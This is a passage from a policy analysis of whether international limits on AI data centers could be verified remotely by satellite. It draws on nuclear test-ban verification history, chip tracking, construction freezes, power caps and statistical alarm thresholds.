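No published study seems to have measured *p* for data centers, so the values in this table are invented. Eight months is slightly longer than Colossus 2 took from land clearing to its first working cluster, and 24 months is slightly longer than the largest sites usually take.

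| Chance of recognition at each monthly review | Found within 8 months | Found within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | over 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 8% | 21% |

Larger sites are easier to find. They have more cooling equipment and usually a substation, so they are more likely to be recognized at each review, and they generally take longer to build, which allows more reviews. A gigawatt campus might belong in the top row, while a site of a few megawatts, with chillers like a supermarket's, might belong in the bottom row or below it.

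More frequent images could make discovery more likely. Korda (2026), a nuclear weapons analyst at FAS, writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that commercial satellite fleets can now photograph the entire globe every day at 50-centimeter resolution. If each daily review had even a 1 percent chance of finding the data center, the formula would give a 91 percent chance of discovery over eight months, or 240 reviews.

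The formula overstates the chance of discovery because it assumes that repeated reviews are independent. The thirtieth photograph of an unchanged roof adds almost no information to the first. If a data center looks like a warehouse to one analyst in March, it will probably look like one to her colleague in April, especially if both learned from the same examples.

The effect can be large. Suppose half of all undeclared sites look like warehouses at every review, and analysts have a 40 percent chance of recognizing each of the others at each review. The average chance of finding a site at the first review is then 20 percent. If every site had an independent 20 percent chance of being found at each review, the chance of finding a given site within eight reviews would be 83 percent. In this example it is only 49 percent, and further reviews can never raise it above 50 percent.

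A different kind of evidence helps more than another similar photograph because it can reveal what the photographs missed. Korda describes one such method, coherent change detection, in which analysts compare radar images from repeated passes along the same path. The comparison can show that something has disturbed a road even when the road looks the same in a photograph. Heavy traffic to a supposedly quiet warehouse would be a reason to look again. Construction also provides new evidence, since a building that looked like a warehouse in spring may have a substation by autumn.

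A nationwide search would also produce false alarms. If a country had 10,000 large industrial buildings and analysts wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, they would have 100 false alarms to resolve. Inspectors could clear each one in an afternoon. Without inspectors, the monitor might have to ask the other government, which could refuse to explain a building that held a legitimate military secret.

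### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Governments have searched for secret nuclear facilities for decades, so there is a record of how such searches turn out. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear materials and sites those states declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) shows that this system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under standard IAEA inspections.

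In the best-known cases, satellite images were seldom what first exposed the secret.

| Case | What exposed it | Known role of satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's program before 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector | Had not shown how large the program was |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2002 | Public announcement by an Iranian exile group | Helped independent analysts identify the site |
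| Libya's program, 2003 | Seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts, shortly before Libya gave the program up | None publicly prominent |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Photographs taken on the ground and inside the building | Showed a building but not its purpose |
| China's missile silo fields, 2021 | A state media video, then a search of satellite images | Revealed the silo fields |

The discovery of China's silo fields is the clearest success for images. Korda recounts that his colleague Hans Kristensen used a short Chinese state media video of a military exercise to locate a training area of about 1,000 square kilometers. China was building new types of silo there under inflatable domes, which protected them from desert weather and hid them from satellites. Within a month, Korda and other researchers had searched northern China for similar domes and found three more fields, with room for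 320 silos. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds.

The researchers succeeded because the video led them to a location, where they found a distinctive shape to look for. Epoch's discovery in Mississippi followed the same pattern, starting from a news report. A state that built many identical data centers would run a similar risk, since identifying one could expose the rest. But a single data center in an industrial district would be more like the Syrian reactor, a visible building whose purpose was hard to establish from above.

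The record may also look better than it should, because nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed. Baker accepts this but doubts that there are many, because governments usually acquire nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which require other states to know about them. This reasoning is weaker for AI, since a government could use an advanced system for its own research without telling anyone.

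Slow detection could also matter more for data centers than it did for nuclear programs. The IAEA sometimes took years to notice the secret programs in Baker's review, and it concluded that the Syrian building had "very likely" been a reactor only several years after Israel bombed it. Even so, all of the programs ended or came to light before they produced a weapon. If a data center took as long to find, its owner could have trained several generations of models by then.

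After Iraq, governments strengthened the system through agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit more kinds of places. The IAEA also accepts tips from national intelligence agencies, and at least some of the tips about three suspect sites in Iran came from states. Inspectors took samples at all three and found processed uranium. Images or informants could supply similar tips about data centers, but an agreement without inspectors would have no equivalent of the samples. Even the stronger system is slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these protocols had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

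### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Another way to find a secret site is to track the specialized parts it needs, as the seized shipment to Libya suggests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should focus more on AI chips than on data centers, for three reasons.

- **Worrying sites may be too small to find reliably.** If developers can combine distant clusters in one training run, even a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips could matter. It would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, so power use alone wouldn't make the cluster stand out.
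- **Chips are closer to what the agreement is meant to control.** In 2024, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to non-AI work. A duty to reveal every site above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors would end up looking for AI chips in them anyway.
- **Few factories can make the chips.** Fewer than 20 fabs are necessary for AI chip production, so monitors could record chips as they leave the fab and follow them from there.

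Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers alone might be enough within one country, where owners are less able to hide from their own government, but not between rival states.

Their first argument is weaker against the limits that suit remote observation. A hidden 6 MW cluster might be worrying, but it wouldn't violate a 100 MW cap. The problem would be that the cap covered too little, which better satellites wouldn't fix.

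Chip tracking also requires consent, which an agreement based on remote observation is meant to do without, and none of its steps can be done by satellite. Scher and Thiergart would first locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, and new ones by monitoring fabs. They would then use cameras, or security features built into the chips, to check whether the chips had moved.

A monitor could still roughly estimate a country's unlocated compute without its consent, by comparing estimates of the country's chip purchases and production with the capacity of its known sites. A large surplus of chips would suggest that the monitor had missed some sites, though it wouldn't show where they were. Such estimates can be imprecise. In Epoch's coverage estimate, which makes this comparison worldwide, the high end of the range for unlocated compute is almost nine times the low end. The comparison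 would be even harder for a country that made its own chips and kept its output secret.

Baker returned to the search problem with four colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They treat the search for undeclared clusters as one of several tasks that a full verification system has to complete, and propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle handle all the tasks:

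1. security features built into AI chips;
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence activities.

The paper lists satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, not among the six. A state could clearly get around each of these methods, or the method covers too little to complete any of the tasks.

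Most of the six layers would be unavailable under an agreement without inspectors. Intelligence activities may work without the other side's cooperation. Foreign governments could also encourage whistleblowers on their own, but they couldn't arrange the regular meetings with staff that the paper recommends. That would leave one complete layer and part of another, supplemented by satellites, without most of the redundancy that the design is supposed to provide.

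People who work on a secret data center may be the most promising remaining source of evidence that it exists. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors from OpenAI, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254 people. Neither count is likely to include many of the workers who built and maintained the data centers. Anyone involved in a similar secret project could reveal the site, although the paper warns that a government could limit this risk by using a small, closely watched group. The paper also expects AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

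### Small, foreign and orbital sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could train advanced models across many sites, each too small to trigger current or proposed reporting rules. It also concludes that the best countermeasures would be chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

Satellites would help very little in detecting such a network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's figures, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, and their cooling would look like that of any small business. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies instead on finding most existing chips when the treaty begins,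 on challenge inspections, and on the technicians who would have to visit every site. Without inspectors, a monitor would have only informants and rough chip counts. If the limit applied only to large data centers, the small sites might not be illegal.

A company from a country that had accepted a limit could rent a data center in a third country. A satellite could photograph that site as easily as one in the company's own country, but the images would rarely show who was using it. If the host country had not signed the agreement, it would have made no promise to leave the site uncovered or to answer questions about it.

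Baker and his colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. They would also require cloud providers and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report could be evidence of complicity. Without such reports, a monitor could see a large foreign site but would need evidence from contracts, chip sales or informants to connect it to a treaty party.

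Data centers in orbit would be the hardest to hide. The AI policy writer Leicht argues that operators couldn't hide them in a bunker or anywhere else. Leicht expects that companies could start putting large numbers of chips in space around the beginning of the 2030s, if launch costs keep falling and engineers solve problems with cooling, communications and maintenance. The startup Starcloud has already run an H100 chip in orbit and plans 88,000 satellites with a total of 20 GW.

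His figures support this. He estimates that a gigawatt would take about 250 launches, and other governments can detect rocket launches from orbit. Starcloud's plan works out to about 230 kilowatts per satellite. If solar panels turn 20 to 30 percent of sunlight into electricity, each satellite would need 550 to 850 square meters of panels. Space agencies routinely track objects far smaller than that.

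Solar panels could make an orbital data center's power use easier to estimate than that of one on the ground. A satellite that runs on sunlight can't steadily use more electricity than its panels produce, and it has no underground cable or neighboring power plant to account for. As on the ground, remote observers couldn't see the chips or what they were computing. A treaty would have to cover orbital data centers explicitly, because a limit on data centers within each party's territory wouldn't apply to them.

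## Could a freeze on new large data centers be checked from orbit?

Under a freeze, any large new building gives a monitor a reason to look closer, which makes undeclared sites somewhat easier to find. A freeze also avoids most of the trouble with power estimates, because it is easier to notice a large new building and recognize what it is than to work out how many megawatts it uses.

The wording of the clause is harder to get right. It might read like this:

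> From the date of signature, no party will allow anyone on its territory to start building a large data center, extend one, or turn another building into one. A data center is large if its roofs cover more than 10,000 square meters, or if more than 30 chillers stand outside it. Parties may finish building the halls on an agreed list.

The numbers are invented, but they are based on real cooling equipment. The 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could support about 200 MW, so 30 of them could support about 50 MW. A real clause would need a separate number for cooling towers, because one tower fan at Google's Omaha site can remove as much heat as nine of those chillers.

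### How American lawmakers define a large data center

By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 US states had proposed temporary halts to data center construction, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). These are domestic measures with other aims, mostly to protect electricity bills, water supplies and neighbors, but their drafters also had to decide what counts as large. Ten of the 14 bills set a minimum size, ranging from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin. Maine's legislature passed a bill with a 20 MW minimum and Vermont's also passed a bill, but both governors vetoed them, ION Analytics reports.

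New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order in July 2026 pausing certain state environmental permits, but not local ones, for data centers of 50 MW or more. Lawyers summarize that threshold differently. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes it as applying to sites "capable of using" 50 MW, whereas Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write of sites "consuming" that much. A site with 60 MW of capacity would typically draw 36 to 48 MW on average, so it might be covered under the first reading and exempt under the second.

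Kosek and Lee point out that New York may require applicants to declare in writing whether their project is a data center. The state can settle such doubts that way, but a foreign monitor has no power to require a declaration.

The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care (DLA Piper, 2026). Those exemptions are sensible in a state law, but in a treaty they would make disputes like the one over Krasnoyarsk more likely, because a government could call any data center a research facility.

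Senator Bernie Sanders's federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is closer in purpose to an AI treaty, since it would halt construction until Congress passes laws that include federal safety reviews of AI products. It covers any site used for AI "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or pipes liquid to individual components. These criteria separate AI data centers from ordinary ones well, but all the distinguishing features are indoors. The bill would let officials check them through subpoenas and inspections.

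### Measuring size in square meters

A treaty could avoid these problems by limiting something that satellites measure directly, such as the area a building covers. In an image with 50-centimeter pixels, an analyst who misjudged both sides of a 100-by-100-meter building by one pixel would get its area wrong by about 1 percent. By comparison, power estimates for well-documented sites can be off by 40 percent.

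The parties would still need to consider power when choosing the limit, because data centers vary greatly in how much power they use under one roof. The table combines figures from the Rockefeller Institute for three proposed sites in New York, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) for Ajman, and Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) for a typical site at the state's threshold.

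| Data center | Floor area (m²) | Power (MW) | MW per 10,000 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajman, UAE | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Typical 50 MW site | 14,000 or more | 50 | 36 or less |
| Massena, New York (proposed) | 135,000 | 635 | 47 |
| Tonawanda, New York (proposed) | 46,000 | 300 | 65 |
| Ilion, New York (proposed) | 23,000 | 200 | 86 |

A hall just under the limit could therefore use 10 MW or 86 MW, depending on its design. The New York figures are developers' plans, which may change, but negotiators should assume the densest design. A monitor wouldn't need to tell the two kinds of hall apart, because both would be legal. A second story would double the power under the same roof, so the clause should also limit height.

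Operators could also build many small halls side by side. In Orangeburg, New York, DataBank wants to add a 15 MW second phase to an existing data center. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the state order doesn't apply because the two phases together are under 50 MW. A treaty should also count phases together. The Sanders bill adds up adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites if they share an owner. Satellites can't see ownership or buried cables, so a treaty would do better to add up all the data halls within a fixed distance of each other, whoever owns them.

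### Which sites count as new

On the day a freeze begins, many sites will be partly built. The 1972 launcher freeze let each side finish the silos it had started. New York's order instead exempts projects whose applications the state had accepted as complete by July 14. The legislature's bill, which Hochul had not signed, would exempt projects that had started construction. The Business Council of New York State complained that the bill left the status of approved but unstarted projects unclear.

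Satellites could check a freeze only by detecting the start of construction, so the treaty would have to say which visible stage counts as a start. Foundations would be a better marker than cleared land because they cost more and show how many halls the owner is building. Clearing is cheap, so companies could bulldoze a dozen fields in the weeks before signature and claim them all as projects under way. The parties could also pick a cutoff date from before the talks became public, since archives of free satellite images would show what stood at each site on that date.

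The list of permitted construction should name individual halls instead of whole campuses, because a clause that let owners finish any campus they had started could permit years of growth. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus would not open until January 2028. It estimated that Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would have the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips when complete, more than three times what Colossus 2 has now. Even a list of individual halls would let capacity grow for a year or two while builders finished them.

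Satellites are well suited to checking such a list because an analyst can compare each new image with an earlier one of the same ground. She can see that a field has become a building without knowing what a data center looks like in that country. A 10,000-square-meter roof fills about 100 pixels even in a free image with ten-meter pixels. Since the treaty permits no new construction beyond the list, seeing no change at a known site is direct evidence of compliance.

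Some proposals would freeze the use of data centers instead. Wisconsin's bill would ban them from operating until certain conditions are met, and an outside observer would find that ban much harder to check.

### When builders convert a factory

A company that converts an existing building skips land clearing, foundations, framing and roofing, the stages satellites record best. SpaceXAI put the original Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The company says the project took 122 days from the start of on-site work to completion, a figure the investment firm BOND repeats. A monitor with one image a month would have had about four chances to notice the work.

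A smaller conversion could be harder to spot. LiquidCool Solutions plans to put a data center in a warehouse of about 10,700 square meters, which already has some power, at the former Loring Air Force Base in Maine. The company's vice chair told The County that the data center could open about six months after financing was complete, and that he could probably accept the 20 MW limit in Maine's bill. He had also promised six months the previous October, so his estimate deserves some doubt.

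The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* covered such conversions by defining a data center to include "a facility within a larger structure". A treaty should cover them too, but the size of the roof would do little to reveal them, since the roof was there before the conversion. That is the main reason to limit cooling equipment as well as area. Colossus had rows of chillers and cooling towers outdoors, which should have made it recognizable as a data center. A conversion with fewer than 30 chillers would still count as large if the whole roof exceeded 10,000 square meters, but the observer might never realize a data center was under it.

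### How much warning a monitor would get

FAS says most data centers take 18 to 30 months from "concept to commissioning". That includes planning before any ground is disturbed, so the period visible from orbit is shorter. Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. The low end was SpaceXAI's own projection for Colossus 2. It was probably too optimistic, since Epoch found enough cooling there for only 350 MW in January 2026, 11 months after land clearing began.

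The time between the first visible work and the first working computers matters most for a freeze. The table shows this sequence for Ajman, a real project moving at a fairly ordinary speed. It starts in October 2024, when images showed the outline of the site, and ends in December 2026, when the first phase is due to be completed. FAS's images stop before the cooling equipment arrived, so the date in the fifth row is a guess, halfway between the roof and the planned opening.

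| Month | Visible stage | What an observer could conclude | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Site outline and a road | Someone is building something large | 26 |
| 6 | Unfinished foundations | The building will exceed the size limit | 20 |
| 10 | Steel frame nearly complete | The size and layout are now clear | 16 |
| 13 | Roof under way | It could still be a warehouse or factory | 13 |
| About 19 | Cooling, generators, substation | It is almost certainly a data center | About 7 |
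| 26 | Planned opening | | 0 |

The observer would know after six months that the building was big enough to violate the freeze, but would need more than a year and a half to be confident that it was a data center. The observer would then have seven months left to confront the other government.

A faster project would leave the observer much less time. Colossus 2 took under eight months. If its cooling equipment had appeared the same fraction of the way through the schedule as in the table, the observer would have had about two months.

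However, the violator would gain only part of its advantage on opening day. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about a fifth of the compute Epoch now estimates for the site. That cluster was still one of the largest in the world, but the other parties would have had another year to respond before the site reached its present size.

The other parties could respond by resuming construction. If both sides build at the same speed, the violator's lead equals the time the others took to detect the violation and decide what to do. At Ajman's pace, parties that argued for three months before acting would be nine months behind if they started arguing when they saw the foundations, and 22 months behind if they waited for the cooling equipment. A freeze is much more useful if the parties agree beforehand to raise questions at the foundation stage.

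### Warehouses and ordinary data centers

Asking about sites early in construction would cause more false alarms. If builders in a large country started 300 warehouses, factories and shopping centers above the size limit in a year, all 300 would look suspicious from their foundations alone. Analysts could rule out most of them within months, as loading bays appeared and no substation did. Some factories and refrigerated warehouses would take longer to rule out because they also have heavy cooling and power equipment.

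The parties could reduce false alarms by raising the limit. At 50,000 square meters, most warehouses would fall below it, but a hall as dense as the one planned for Ilion could then legally use 430 MW. The other government could also say in advance what each large building was for. Such announcements can be inaccurate, as Khazna's was about Ajman, so monitors would have to keep checking, but they would have a specific claim to check.

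The freeze covers every large data center, so detecting a new one that has nothing to do with AI wouldn't be a false alarm. Governments might object to halting construction of large data centers for banking, video and ordinary cloud storage, but any exemption would have to depend on something visible from orbit.

### New chips in old halls

The biggest gap in a construction freeze is that owners could still replace the chips in existing halls. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power and compute equal to 818,000 H100s. If Amazon refitted it with equipment that matched the performance per megawatt of the chips at Stargate Abilene, its compute would rise 57 percent, to the equivalent of about 1,290,000 H100s. A new 380 MW data center with Abilene's chips would add about as much compute. The new equipment might need different cooling, and an observer might notice that work. But if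 total power stayed the same, the refit would not necessarily change anything outdoors.

Refitting a data center can also be quicker than building one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large order of chips takes about half a year, while constructing a data center takes one to two years, or two to three for a very large one. Owners could also fill empty racks.

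The Sanders bill would close this gap by prohibiting the "upgrading" of existing AI data centers as well as the construction of new ones. A treaty could also ban upgrades, but without inspectors, outsiders could not tell whether a truck was delivering better chips or replacements for broken ones. Parties that relied on satellites alone would have to accept upgrades as legal.

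## Could a power cap or a ban on gigawatt-scale sites be checked from orbit?

A cap on each site's power would let owners build new data centers and replace old chips, as long as no site exceeded the limit. Unlike a construction freeze, it would limit how much power an owner could add to an existing site along with better chips. But a monitor could no longer rely on spotting new buildings. It would have to estimate how many megawatts each large site can use, and decide how high an estimate would justify an accusation.

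### Which megawatts count

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power at 946 MW. Whether the site would exceed a 1,000 MW limit depends on which power uses the limit covers.

| What the limit counts | Colossus 2, August 2026 | Against 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | About 830 MW | Under |
| IT power | 946 MW | Under |
| Facility power, at Epoch's default PUE of 1.4 | 1,324 MW | Over |
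| Average draw, at 60 to 80 percent of facility power | 795–1,060 MW | Either |

SpaceXAI could cite the second row and a rival government the third, and both would be right. (Epoch has since raised its estimate to 1,246 MW of IT power, which is over the limit by all four measures.)

Average draw is the worst quantity to cap, because nobody can yet measure it well from orbit and because a site could idle for most of a year and then run at full power when it mattered. Facility power suits a treaty better, since it covers everything the site's supply has to feed. But an operator who cut PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 through more efficient cooling could run 17 percent more computing equipment under the same cap.

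The limit also has to apply to whole campuses. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power in 18 buildings, an average of 58 MW each, so a cap of 100 MW per building would not affect it.

A treaty would have to define where a campus ends, and Epoch's rule of thumb of 10 km between buildings is too loose for that. If three buildings stand in a row, 8 km apart, the first and third are 16 km apart, and it's unclear whether they belong to the same campus. A stricter rule would forbid more than 1,000 MW within any circle 10 km across. Owners could still spread a project over a wider area to stay under the limit, as they could with any limit of this kind.

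A circle can also contain several companies' buildings. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have sites in or near one business park, and one company could use up the other two's allowance. That may be tolerable, because a treaty binds governments, and the government could decide which company gets the megawatts.

Even with these definitions, the date of a breach can be a guess. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives October 19, 2026, as the date the site passed a gigawatt of IT power, when the last two of its 18 buildings supposedly opened. The newest satellite image it lists, from June 3, shows equipment still being installed around both buildings. Epoch estimated the October date using a rule of thumb that buildings open five months after their roofs are finished, then added four months for the unfinished equipment. That method is reasonable for a database, but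 it would be weak evidence for accusing a government.

### Where to set the alarm

An observer who accused every site with an estimated power above 1,000 MW would wrongly accuse half of the sites that are exactly at the cap. The threshold for an accusation therefore has to be higher than the cap, and Epoch's error figure is enough to calculate how much higher.

On a bell curve, 80 percent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. If Epoch's errors follow one on a logarithmic scale, its 80 percent range, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ:

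σ = ln 1.4 / 1.28 ≈ 0.26

To accuse a site exactly at the cap only 1 percent of the time, the alarm must be 2.33 standard deviations above it:

alarm = 1,000 MW × e<sup>2.33σ</sup> ≈ 1,840 MW

A site of 2,000 MW, twice the legal size, would then set off the alarm only 62 percent of the time. Three independent estimates of the same quality would detect it much more often, because averaging their logarithms divides σ by the square root of three. The last column of the table uses a larger error, which seems prudent for a closed country, where 80 percent of estimates might be within a factor of 2 of the true value.

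| | One estimate, factor 1.4 | Three independent estimates, factor 1.4 | One estimate, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm level | 1,840 MW | 1,420 MW | 3,520 MW |
| Chance of flagging a 1,200 MW site | 5% | 13% | 2% |
| Chance of flagging a 1,500 MW site | 22% | 64% | 6% |
| Chance of flagging a 2,000 MW site | 62% | 99% | 15% |
| Chance of flagging a 3,000 MW site | 97% | Over 99% | 38% |

In a closed country, then, a single estimate would probably miss a site three times the legal size.

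The 1 percent chance of wrongly accusing a site at the cap is a choice. If a country had 20 sites exactly at the cap, the chance of wrongly accusing at least one would be 18 percent. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that governments have always set such standards politically. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither government based its number on seismology.

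The parties could also use two alarm thresholds, since a private question does less damage than a public accusation. If they asked about any site with an estimate above 1,400 MW, they would question a site exactly at the cap 10 percent of the time and a 2,000 MW site 91 percent of the time. They could make accusations only when an estimate exceeded 1,840 MW or a question got no convincing answer.

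### Why more photographs don't help much

The errors in the table's three estimates have to have different causes. Ten photographs of the same chillers don't meet that condition, because if the formula overstates that chiller model's cooling capacity, the estimate from every photograph will be too high.

Suppose, for illustration, that miscounting and mismeasuring contribute an error of about 10 percent in each image, and the rest of σ comes from the formula and the owner's choice of equipment. Ten images would nearly eliminate the counting and measuring error but leave the rest unchanged. The alarm threshold could then drop from 1,840 MW to about 1,770 MW, which is hardly worth the cost of the images.

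Estimates from different kinds of equipment are better evidence. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch had a company filing that implied 946 MW of IT power, cooling that could support about 850 MW, and generators that could support about 900 MW. The three figures are close, but the filing isn't remote observation, and the other two could share an error. For example, an owner planning to expand may install extra chillers and turbines together, which would make both estimates too high.

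If the errors of three methods had a correlation of 0.5, the alarm threshold would be about 1,650 MW instead of 1,420 MW, and a 2,000 MW site would trigger the alarm 82 percent of the time. At New Carlisle, which has no visible coolers, Epoch relied on permits, chip efficiency and third-party reports as well as images.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

Governments have already argued at length over a numerical limit that had to be checked with uncertain estimates sharing a common error. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. They meant to check compliance mainly with seismometers outside each other's territory. Both countries began complying with the treaty in 1976, although the US Senate had not approved it.

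*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides verification into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion, and estimating its size. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but estimating size was "remarkably contentious". Similarly, a gigawatt data center is easy to detect and fairly easy to identify from orbit, but its power use is hard to measure.

Seismologists estimated a nuclear test's size, or yield, from the strength of the waves it sent through the ground, using a formula fitted to explosions of known yield in Nevada and the Algerian Sahara. Hot rock deep under those sites absorbs much of the waves' energy. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries waves much better, so an explosion of the same yield looked bigger there, and the formula needed a correction.

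American scientists had reason to know that the formula used for Nevada could overstate the size of tests elsewhere. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965. Yet when the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring center reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could still look like violations.

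Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of a nuclear test ban treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and criticized the treaty for lacking verification guarantees. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology.

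The most useful check was to apply the same method to Soviet and American tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, as did about the same number of American tests. Random error should produce this result when both sides comply and some tests are at the limit.

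Officials also misused the error range. They told Congress that estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and it was just as likely to be measured above 600. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the officials were looking for a reason to keep testing. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that had installed its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, but the congressional study supports him on the statistics.

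The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismometers with an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. In August and September 1988, each country let the other measure one explosion this way at its own test site. The American cables in Nevada gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to be an American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140.

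The Kazakhstan explosion mattered more for the old dispute, because the Americans now had a Soviet test whose yield they had measured themselves. The Soviet government also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Seismologists could use these yields to work out the disputed correction for Kazakhstan. For four other Soviet tests with published yields, readings in Norway of one type of seismic wave were consistent with an error factor of 1.3, though four is a small sample.

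The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification. It entered into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

### Why random error is less reassuring at a data center

The congressional study argued that a government can't rely on random error to cheat, because it doesn't know which way the error will go and each further illegal test is another chance of being caught. If each illegal test had a 62 percent chance of setting off an alarm, three tests would have a 95 percent chance of setting off at least one.

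That argument is weaker for data centers. An owner builds a site once, and much of the error in estimating its power stays the same until the equipment changes. A 2,000 MW site that happens to look like 1,500 MW will keep looking that way.

A government could also make a site look smaller than it is by choosing coolers and operating points that give up to twice the capacity Epoch's formula predicts, or by copying Amazon's design.

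### Calibration visits

A habit of buying spare equipment could bias power estimates the way Kazakhstan's cold rock biased yield estimates. If operators in one country installed 30 percent more cooling than the formula assumes, all their sites would look 30 percent too large. A site exactly at the cap would then trigger the single-estimate alarm 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Combining three methods allows a lower alarm threshold, but if all three shared this bias, the same site would trigger the alarm 28 percent of the time. Combining methods makes a shared bias more dangerous because the observer becomes more confident in the wrong number.

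According to the congressional study, calibration is the most important way to reduce the uncertainty. In its figures, 95 percent of true values fall within a factor of 2 of the estimate with the methods then in use, about 1.5 with additional types of wave, and 1.3 at a calibrated test site. If calibrated power estimates also had 95 percent of true values within a factor of 1.3, the alarm could be set at about 1,370 MW using a single estimate, and it would almost never miss a 2,000 MW site. Nobody has shown that data center estimates can be that accurate.

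A calibration visit to a declared data center could be short:

1. Visitors connect their own meters to every source of power at the site.
2. The operator runs the computers as close to full load as possible for a few hours.
3. Satellites photograph the site in visible and infrared light while the meters are running.
4. The visitors record the make, settings and number of the coolers, including spares.

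The visitors should bring their own meters because figures supplied by the host would prove little. The original test-ban protocol called for an exchange of data on past tests, but many experts doubted the value of the exchange because the treaty had no independent check on the yields. The protocol also called for two calibration tests in each geologically distinct area. A data center agreement would similarly need a visit for each main cooling design. The visitors would need to pick each site from a list, because a host could otherwise offer an unusually efficient one.

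Such visits go beyond remote observation, but they require much less access than inspections of suspect sites because the visitors would never need to enter a computing hall or see a chip. What they learned would stay useful until operators changed their equipment, even if a government later withdrew its consent.

Daley warns that better monitoring also enables better spying, and wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information. A test at full load does this fairly well, because it reveals how much power the site can use but not how busy it normally is. He also recommends joint technical tests before negotiators commit to positions. In the test-ban case, the joint experiment came 12 years after the first complaints.

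The parties could write the results into the treaty as a counting rule, like the SALT II rules on which launchers counted as holding multi-warhead missiles. Each chiller of a certain type would count as a fixed number of megawatts, and each building of the New Carlisle type would count as a different number. Compliance would then depend on identifying and counting equipment, which satellites do better than estimating power. The rule would have to assume the highest operating point to stop owners from choosing coolers that outperform their assigned number, so it would overcount the power of most honest sites.

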